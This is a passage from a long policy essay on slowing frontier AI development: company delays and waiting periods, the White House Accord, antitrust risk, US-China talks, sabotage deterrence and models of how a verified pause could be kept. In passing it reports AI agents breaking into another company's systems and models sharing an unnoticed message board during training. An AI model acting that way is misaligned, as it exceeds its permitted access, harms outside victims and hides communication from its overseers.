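Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and a shared system for reporting incidents. The first goal it listed was to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, while finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. The speed of this kind of work had alarmed Amodei. OpenAI may have been sincere about both aims, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would probably pay more attention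 to the automated researcher.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed calls to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

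The accord is the only explicit coordination in this sequence, because the companies accepted stated terms. It resembles the Stockholm document of 1986, which governments also negotiated without making it legally binding. The terms Reuters describes concern how each company checks itself, and a company could meet both deadlines while developing AI as fast as before. But auditors might later make a limit on speed possible, much as standard terms of business helped the sugar refiners notice price cuts.

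### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

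Rojas lists several other measures. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from model development to areas such as alignment and security. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it could test that model further. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

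None of this depended on what rivals did. Of the Cold War strategies, it most resembled GRIT, since Anthropic announced a modest concession, carried it out and urged others to accept similar rules. But Osgood had wanted the first concessions to be easy to verify. OpenAI had no way of knowing whether Anthropic's researchers were using a model on the thirteenth day, though it could see whether Anthropic released one in December.

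Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The two men also called for shared safety standards (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). They proposed rules for the whole industry rather than a delay to match Anthropic's.

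### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results for two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

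| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |

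The six-week delay gains only a few days because it happens once and holds up only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods, so they will have more to put into the run when it starts. The two-week wait gains a month because it recurs with each new model and interrupts the loop in which better models do faster research.

A simple calculation shows how the waits add up. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a company working at the old speed during a 14-day wait does only what it could have done in seven days with the new model, so it loses a week. If two new models arrive before the first milestone and four before the second, the company reaches the first milestone two weeks late and the second four weeks late. With 60-day waits, the delays would be two months and four months. These results are close to the published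 estimates, although the AI Futures model is far more detailed and comes with a strong caution that the uncertainty is large.

Amodei said the smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the six weeks. A postponement of two to three days implies that only 5 to 7 per cent of the delay remains, though the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the postponement. The two claims may be about different things, since Anthropic's next model could come out several weeks late while dangerous capabilities, which depend on research as a whole, arrive almost on time.

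The estimate for the 14-day wait may be too high. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and applies it only to models that advance the frontier, but a company could also make progress through many small improvements. If only one company waits, the overall delay also depends on its rivals' progress. Suppose Anthropic would reach a milestone a week before a rival that doesn't wait, but its own waits delay it by four weeks. The rival then gets there first, and the world reaches the milestone only one week later than it otherwise would have.

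None of these figures measures how well the companies use the time. A hundred engineers working on security for six weeks might prevent a theft that the model does not include. But four weeks is about 8 per cent of a year, and Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks many years are needed.

### What a rival can see

Companies can watch each other's releases closely, because anyone can buy access to a new model and test it, but they cannot normally observe a rival's training runs or how it uses models it has not released. Releases also matter less than this internal work when companies are racing to use AI to improve AI. A company that kept its best model from the public and used it to develop the next one would look restrained while it was speeding up.

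Even a developer may not know what its own models are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. This is a version of the control problem that Downs and colleagues identified, because a company cannot reliably promise restraint on behalf of systems it does not fully control.

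Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap, and Amodei calls them the key step for making commitments verifiable. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Evaluators would learn commercial secrets as well as whether the company was complying, and governments refused inspectors because of the same risk of exposing secrets. An independent body has less reason than a rival to exploit what it learns, so companies may accept evaluators more readily than the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators' reports, which would not cover companies that had not let evaluators in.

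### Three possible limits

The companies and their critics have discussed three main ways to limit the pace.

| Limit | What it would require | What someone has to judge or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Each company uses no more than a set amount of computing power for AI research | Which computers are doing research and which are serving customers |
| Waiting period | A company does not use a new frontier model to improve later ones for a set number of days | Whether a model is new enough to count, and what researchers use it for |
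| Safety case | A company does not train or deploy a more capable model until it can show that its safeguards are good enough | Whether the evidence of safety is convincing |

A waiting period is the easiest rule to state, but it could be any number of days. Anthropic chose 14 for itself, Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90, and no number stands out the way "no gas" did. The simplest rule would be a complete ban on using AI to improve AI. Amodei argues that this has no clear boundary either, because companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. Full self-improvement without human involvement is at the far end of a continuous range.

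A longer wait also gives a company more reason to cheat. In the earlier calculation, a company that secretly skipped a 14-day wait would gain seven days on each model, while one that skipped a 90-day wait would gain 45 days. Rivals who watched only releases would almost never notice, so a long wait would depend heavily on evaluators to detect cheating.

The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps to safety cases. The companies would have to negotiate the level of a cap, but once they had chosen a figure and agreed on what counts as research, an inspector could measure compliance. With a safety case, two honest experts might look at the same model and disagree. Lifland concedes that contested judgements are hard to avoid given the current science of risk assessment, but still thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model. OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence would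 be even harder to apply, because there is no agreed unit for how far a machine's intelligence exceeds a person's, and the limit would change.

Stopping all frontier training would be simpler than any of these. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate internationally. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

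### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a company can make its rivals more careful without any agreement, an idea he calls the "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed commercially. Its rivals then copy the practice because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or public approval.

Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic tries to change the payoffs so that its rivals gain by being careful whatever Anthropic does. This differs from tit-for-tat because Anthropic doesn't threaten to drop the practice if others fail to adopt it.

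The argument is plausible for practices that burden a company much less than losing a good engineer would. However, Amodei is an interested party whose evidence is his own experience, and his essay does not name a practice that spread this way. Embedded evaluators might become an example. Anthropic adopted them first, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord recommended similar steps across the industry. But because the government was involved, competition for staff and customers would not be the only cause.

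Slowing down is a harder test, because a company that slows down loses the lead that makes others want to copy it. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. A rival may also copy the leader's reasoning for staying ahead instead of its caution. Felstead observes that each company may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, in which case none of them slows down.

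The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejects the strategy's basic premise. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urges safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. If many left, a company might lose staff even if its practices were good, and the people who remained might care less about safety. Amodei's own proposals suggest that setting a good example is not enough. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to control the pace of frontier development.

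### When a pause becomes an illegal agreement

The Sherman Act bans price fixing as part of a wider prohibition on agreements in restraint of trade. That prohibition could cover a joint pause but not a company slowing down by itself. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to restrict output are among these, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as one.

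Good intentions might not be a defense under antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

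Companies are more likely to sustain a pause if they commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and penalise cheating. These steps also create evidence that an agreement exists, so the law discourages them.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. According to Stan, the complaint cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman had replied that companies need not wait for an exemption,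 which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

The companies' conduct since then gives the plaintiffs only limited support. OpenAI paused after its own failures, Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, and both continued to release models in between. Rivals carrying out an agreement to slow down would probably have acted more alike. The private talks that Lehane confirmed could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for an exemption.

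Felstead suggests two ways to reduce the legal risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The two agencies have already opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors. Congress could also require developers to stop when a model passes a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This second option would give companies more protection, but Felstead considers it less likely in the near term.

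Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. The laboratory evidence partly supports him, since talking helped Fonseca and Normann's players raise prices. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Customers might be suspicious of it for the same reason, because a company that no longer fears being overtaken has less reason to improve its product or cut its price. A narrow exemption could limit what the companies may discuss and require an official to be present, but Amodei's proposal would not require the government to take part.

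### The pauses proposed in 2023

Others proposed a joint pause well before the companies did. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

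Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offered a more detailed plan in the same year. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. All would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, each company would decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stronger versions, the companies would sign an agreement with one another, or each would sign a contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks the voluntary version carries little legal risk, the agreement carries a great deal, and the auditor version falls in between.

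OpenAI followed part of this plan in August and September 2026, when it found a problem, stopped, published an account and set conditions for starting again. The plan also called for other developers to stop, but they did not join the pause. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's delay came more than three months after OpenAI's first pause, and Amodei said it was not a response to any incident.

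### Whether a few people could simply agree

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, argues that coordination may be easy because few people would have to take part. The lawsuit names four companies and the White House Accord has six, and their chief executives can speak to one another whenever they like. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace also questioned whether AI development is really a prisoner's dilemma. If an unsafe system would be a disaster for whoever built it, there is no advantage in building it first. Each developer might then stop if it had reliable news that the others were holding back.

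The experiments with price-setting firms support part of this argument. Groups of four seldom kept prices high until they could talk. Four companies may therefore be few enough to cooperate, but only if they can negotiate, which competition law discourages. The players in those experiments also saw every price afterwards, while an AI company cannot see its rivals' training runs.

Another reply is that the chief executives may disagree about the payoffs. In a paper Felstead quotes, the philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem in which each company believes it would benefit from defecting. A leader who thinks the danger is small, or trusts their own company to handle it, will still want to win. Altman could telephone the others himself, but he expected agreement to be difficult. Chief executives also answer to investors, and a new company could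 try to catch up while the established ones waited.

The number of people needed also depends on how long the pause is meant to last. A few American executives might together manage a delay of some months. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the Chinese government would also have to be involved.

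## The United States and China on advanced AI

The American and Chinese governments began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the first on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration held one round in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. No measure the two governments have announced since then limits how fast either country develops AI.

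### What the two governments have announced

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists among the results an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

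These are negotiated terms, so they count as explicit coordination, but they commit the two governments only to communicate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi called for safeguards during the visit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Trump sounded more favourable after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt report him saying that the two leaders agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep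 humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

The rule about military operations is fairly simple, but "major" and "involved" are open to wide interpretation. An officer who takes two seconds to approve each target a computer suggests is involved in some sense. A rival watching the missiles arrive could not tell whether anyone had approved them. Because rivals can observe almost nothing about compliance, each government will follow the rule only as far as its own commanders want to.

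The incident channel may be more useful. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. If runaway agents from one country attacked a ministry in the other, the victim could easily mistake the attack for a government operation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this kind of private misperception leads to conflict. A quick call could let both sides treat the attack as an accident, although it would also reveal to a rival that a system had failed. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

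Competition has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

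### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for restraint without an agreement comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, fearing that the state would dominate them or that they would suffer if it lost control of its AI. The expectation of sabotage should therefore deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The responses they describe range from spying and covert interference to open attacks on data centres.

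Under ordinary tacit restraint, a rival that responds to cheating by racing may already be too far behind for its response to matter. The proposal addresses this weakness through sabotage, which doesn't require the rival to catch up. If the sabotage works, the cheat gains no permanent advantage, so even a patient government loses its reason to attempt a breakout.

However, the threat can deter only if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems doing AI research by themselves at great speed. Such automation is a matter of degree, as Amodei pointed out about company pledges, and nobody can say at what point it becomes a bid for dominance. A very large data centre is easier to recognise, but both countries build those to serve ordinary customers. Satellites can detect these buildings, which are mostly permitted, but not the research inside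 them that the threat is meant to prevent.

Timing is another difficulty. A new data centre takes many months to build, but a company can begin automating research in one it already has. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Half of that improvement comes in about the last three months. A government that waited for clear evidence might have only those three months to collect it, debate it and act.

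If a state acted earlier, it would often be wrong. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise an alarm for 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 innocent projects. If the state attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its targets would be innocent.

Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this problem because retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. MAIM is closer to preventive war. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by moving its nuclear weapons work into secret facilities. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack also made Saddam Hussein more committed to building a bomb. A state that feared sabotage could likewise spread its computers among hidden sites, which would make later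 bids even harder to detect.

Tacit bargaining depends on each side recognizing the other's actions as a response to its own conduct. The target of covert sabotage may not make that connection, since a training run that fails because of interference can look like one that fails because of a programming error. An engineer who finds an unexplained fault will probably just fix it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of these problems. They recommend that governments explain beforehand how they would escalate, distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, put data centres far from cities and consider inspections. These measures would make the threat of sabotage safer, but they would also require the rivals to discuss definitions and access, which makes sabotage more a possible way to enforce an agreement than an alternative to one.

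### Two plans for a negotiated pause

The AI Futures Project set out an explicit alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under supervision, pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Each side opens its research to the other.

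Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would halt much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. It would require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility.

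The two limits are consistent with each other. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned total. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would need less than three days. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing many very small groups of chips, but they would have to find a large one within a week of it starting to run.

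Rivals would not settle on 10^24 or sixteen without talking. The right number also changes as methods improve. By a common estimate, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, so after two years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what once took nine times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. On paper, this makes the agreement harder to evade, but research is far harder to monitor than a warehouse full of chips. The institute's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

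### What inspectors would have to see

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the same institute examine how governments could verify such an agreement. Methods that work from outside are better at finding equipment than at showing how people use it.

| What to check | From outside | With access | What cheats could still hide |
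|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and estimates of factory output | Serial numbers and physical counts | Smuggled chips and those from undeclared factories |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Visits to declared and suspected sites | Small sites, or computers inside an ordinary factory |
| Training runs | Very little | Computer records, repeated calculations, devices attached to chips | Training disguised as service to customers |
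| Research | Publications, hiring and defectors | Interviews with staff | New methods that only a few people know |

Chips are a good place to start monitoring because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a training run needs thousands. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory, much as American monitors once checked missiles leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. But China would have to open its growing chip industry to foreign monitors, and both countries already own many untracked chips.

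Checking a training run requires much more. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used between copies. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the calculations and sees whether they produce the next copy. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking twenty intervals would have a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record. The developer could still leave a forbidden run out of the records, so inspectors would also have to account for all the time the chips spent working.

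An inspector who can repeat a training run has access to the model and the data, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. The same computers may also be serving banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off between inspecting enough to detect violations and inspecting so much that secrets are exposed. It is particularly severe for AI because a data centre, unlike a missile factory, can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change.

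START's inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design, and engineers hope to do something similar with AI. A device attached to a chip might report only that a calculation had exceeded a limit, or a sealed computer in a neutral building might repeat part of a training run and report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart find that governments could begin sooner with more intrusive methods, because many of the less intrusive ones need further research. Both governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the devices, which would be difficult because each accuses the other of hacking.

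### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan calculates how long such a pause could last if each country remained free to leave. In the calculation, one country leads by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has learned, and copying accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at the start. As it catches up, it has less to copy and slows down. A leader that stopped completely would therefore stay ahead for about 12 months, twice its original lead.

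Suppose that both countries stop improving their AI, and the follower then secretly restarts. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to overtake it, minus the time the leader needs to restart. A follower that restarted on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. The gap between the two countries' best models would look the same throughout the pause, but both countries would keep building data centres, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which either country could advance doubles every year. A follower that waited two years before restarting could do research four times as fast as on the first day, and would overtake the leader in 5.74 months.

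The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Gan sets them at 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0.6 for holding back alone. Each payoff is the assumed value of survival and control, discounted for the risk of catastrophe, minus development costs. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, and expects to share control equally unless one side breaks out. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and costs of 0.2, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

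If the victim discovers the breakout in time, it starts developing again, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, where q is the chance of discovery in time. If q is at least 32 per cent, cheating is no better than holding back, which is worth 2.5. Inspectors who have 12 months to find a secret programme can reach 32 per cent with much less effort than inspectors who have six.

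Gan's condition for a voluntary agreement is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either side gains from cooperating. Each country has to pay for the monitoring, and an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each side would pay |
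|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would think it worth the cost. Gan then varies the example in several ways.

| Change | Last month in which both sides could sustain the pause |
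|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the calculation stops applying, not where cooperation breaks down. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and by then too little of it remains for a secret programme to overtake before it ends.

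A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would overtake it in 4.4 months instead of 12, and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not begin a pause at the original cost, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough. American controls on chip exports could therefore make a pause easier to keep by holding down China's computing power. But a large American lead has a drawback. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and the last month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8. This fits Fearon's finding that the side with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat.

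The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and took several figures about the pace of AI from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The game's risks are also milder than those in the scenario behind it. With the scenario's risks, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the victim would at first rather be overtaken than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible until six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. Both sides could then sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

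Governments might also want more than deterrence. At a detection rate of 32 per cent, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either side in the example would accept. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes it. In the scenario, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to surpass human scientists.

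Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires, but the most important omission is what a rival learns from inspections. If the lost secrets were worth as much as the inspections cost, the total cost would double, and no agreement would be possible from the first day. Monitoring devices that reveal less could therefore matter as much as cheaper inspectors.

Growing computing power puts pressure on the pause, and Gan takes that growth as given. An agreement could limit the growth by capping the production of new chips, as countries once limited the building of new battleships. The response window would then shrink more slowly or stop shrinking, though companies and their customers would lose much of the growth they want from existing AI. A pause as long as the five years in Plan A might require such a cap.

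### Sharing knowledge with the country behind

A leader could also share knowledge with countries behind it in return for a promise not to compete dangerously. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models this exchange and compares it with the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear technology.

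The form of the leader's help to the follower matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose winning a race is worth 10, the follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and racing carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 1.4 to the follower (0.7 × 0.2 × 10) and 5.6 to the leader (0.7 × 0.8 × 10). If the follower holds back, the leader can go slowly and cut the risk to 10 per cent, which raises the leader's expected value to 9. The leader can offer the follower benefits worth 2 and keep 7, so both do better than in a race.

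However, if the leader hands over knowledge all at once, the follower can use it to race. If the knowledge raises the follower's chance of winning to 30 per cent, racing is worth 2.1, and the follower keeps whatever else it has learned. The leader would do better to offer something it can withdraw, such as continuing access to its models. Schelling's instalments work for the same reason. But the follower might not want to depend on a service that the US government could cut off, and China has good reason to expect restrictions.

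Help with AI research also shortens the response window by bringing the follower closer to the leader. A close race can be more dangerous even if nobody cheats. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can improve their chance of winning by taking less care. They find that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that sees it is almost level has more to gain from cutting corners. Observable feedback can therefore make things worse when rivals are simply racing, although it helps rivals who are trying to keep to a limit.

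Safety knowledge is easier to share because it need not make a rival faster. Gan considers cases in which the follower's programme continues after the leader has finished. When the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 94 to 47 per cent if the follower uses half of the leader's safety progress. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers it only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the leader has had little time to learn anything worth sharing. In practice, safety knowledge overlaps with knowledge that improves capabilities. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, so a government could not always tell which kind it was sharing.

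### Whether racing is safer

People who want the United States to race argue that a strong lead gives it time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous point, while a two-month lead would not. Bessent similarly holds that American superiority is the best defence. Amodei adds that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to dominate others, so a mistake about China's intentions might be impossible to correct.

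Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let one state dominate all others, its rivals would have reason to go to war to prevent it, and the state that built it might be unable to control it. Katzke and Futerman think the rivals face a problem of trust, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Better verification could then be enough to stop the race, unless one government believed it could win safely.

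Gan's scenario can be used to compare the two strategies, though it starts from the pessimistic assumption that a country developing AI at full speed, with no rival, has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other | Chance if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
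| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Slowing down helps the leading country a great deal if the winner can then make the other country's AI harmless. In that case, a 12-month pause by the leader alone works almost as well as a 12-month pause by both countries, which carries a 27 per cent risk. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A leader acting alone would be overtaken if it paused for more than a year, while extending a mutual pause to three years would reduce the risk to about 2 per cent.

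If the winner cannot end the danger, neither strategy does well unless the follower also improves its safety. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what the winner could do to the loser. MAIM's supporters expect rivals to use force to prevent dominance, and interfering with another country's AI programme comes close to that. The table does not include the risk of war.

Supporters of both strategies have reason to protect AI companies from theft. Halving how fast knowledge spreads to the follower would let the leader pause alone for about 15 months instead of 12, and reduce the risk from 29 to 18 per cent. Under an agreement, it would also give inspectors more time to find a secret programme. Chip controls have a similar effect, but China cannot easily tell whether the United States is trying to gain time for caution or preparing to win.
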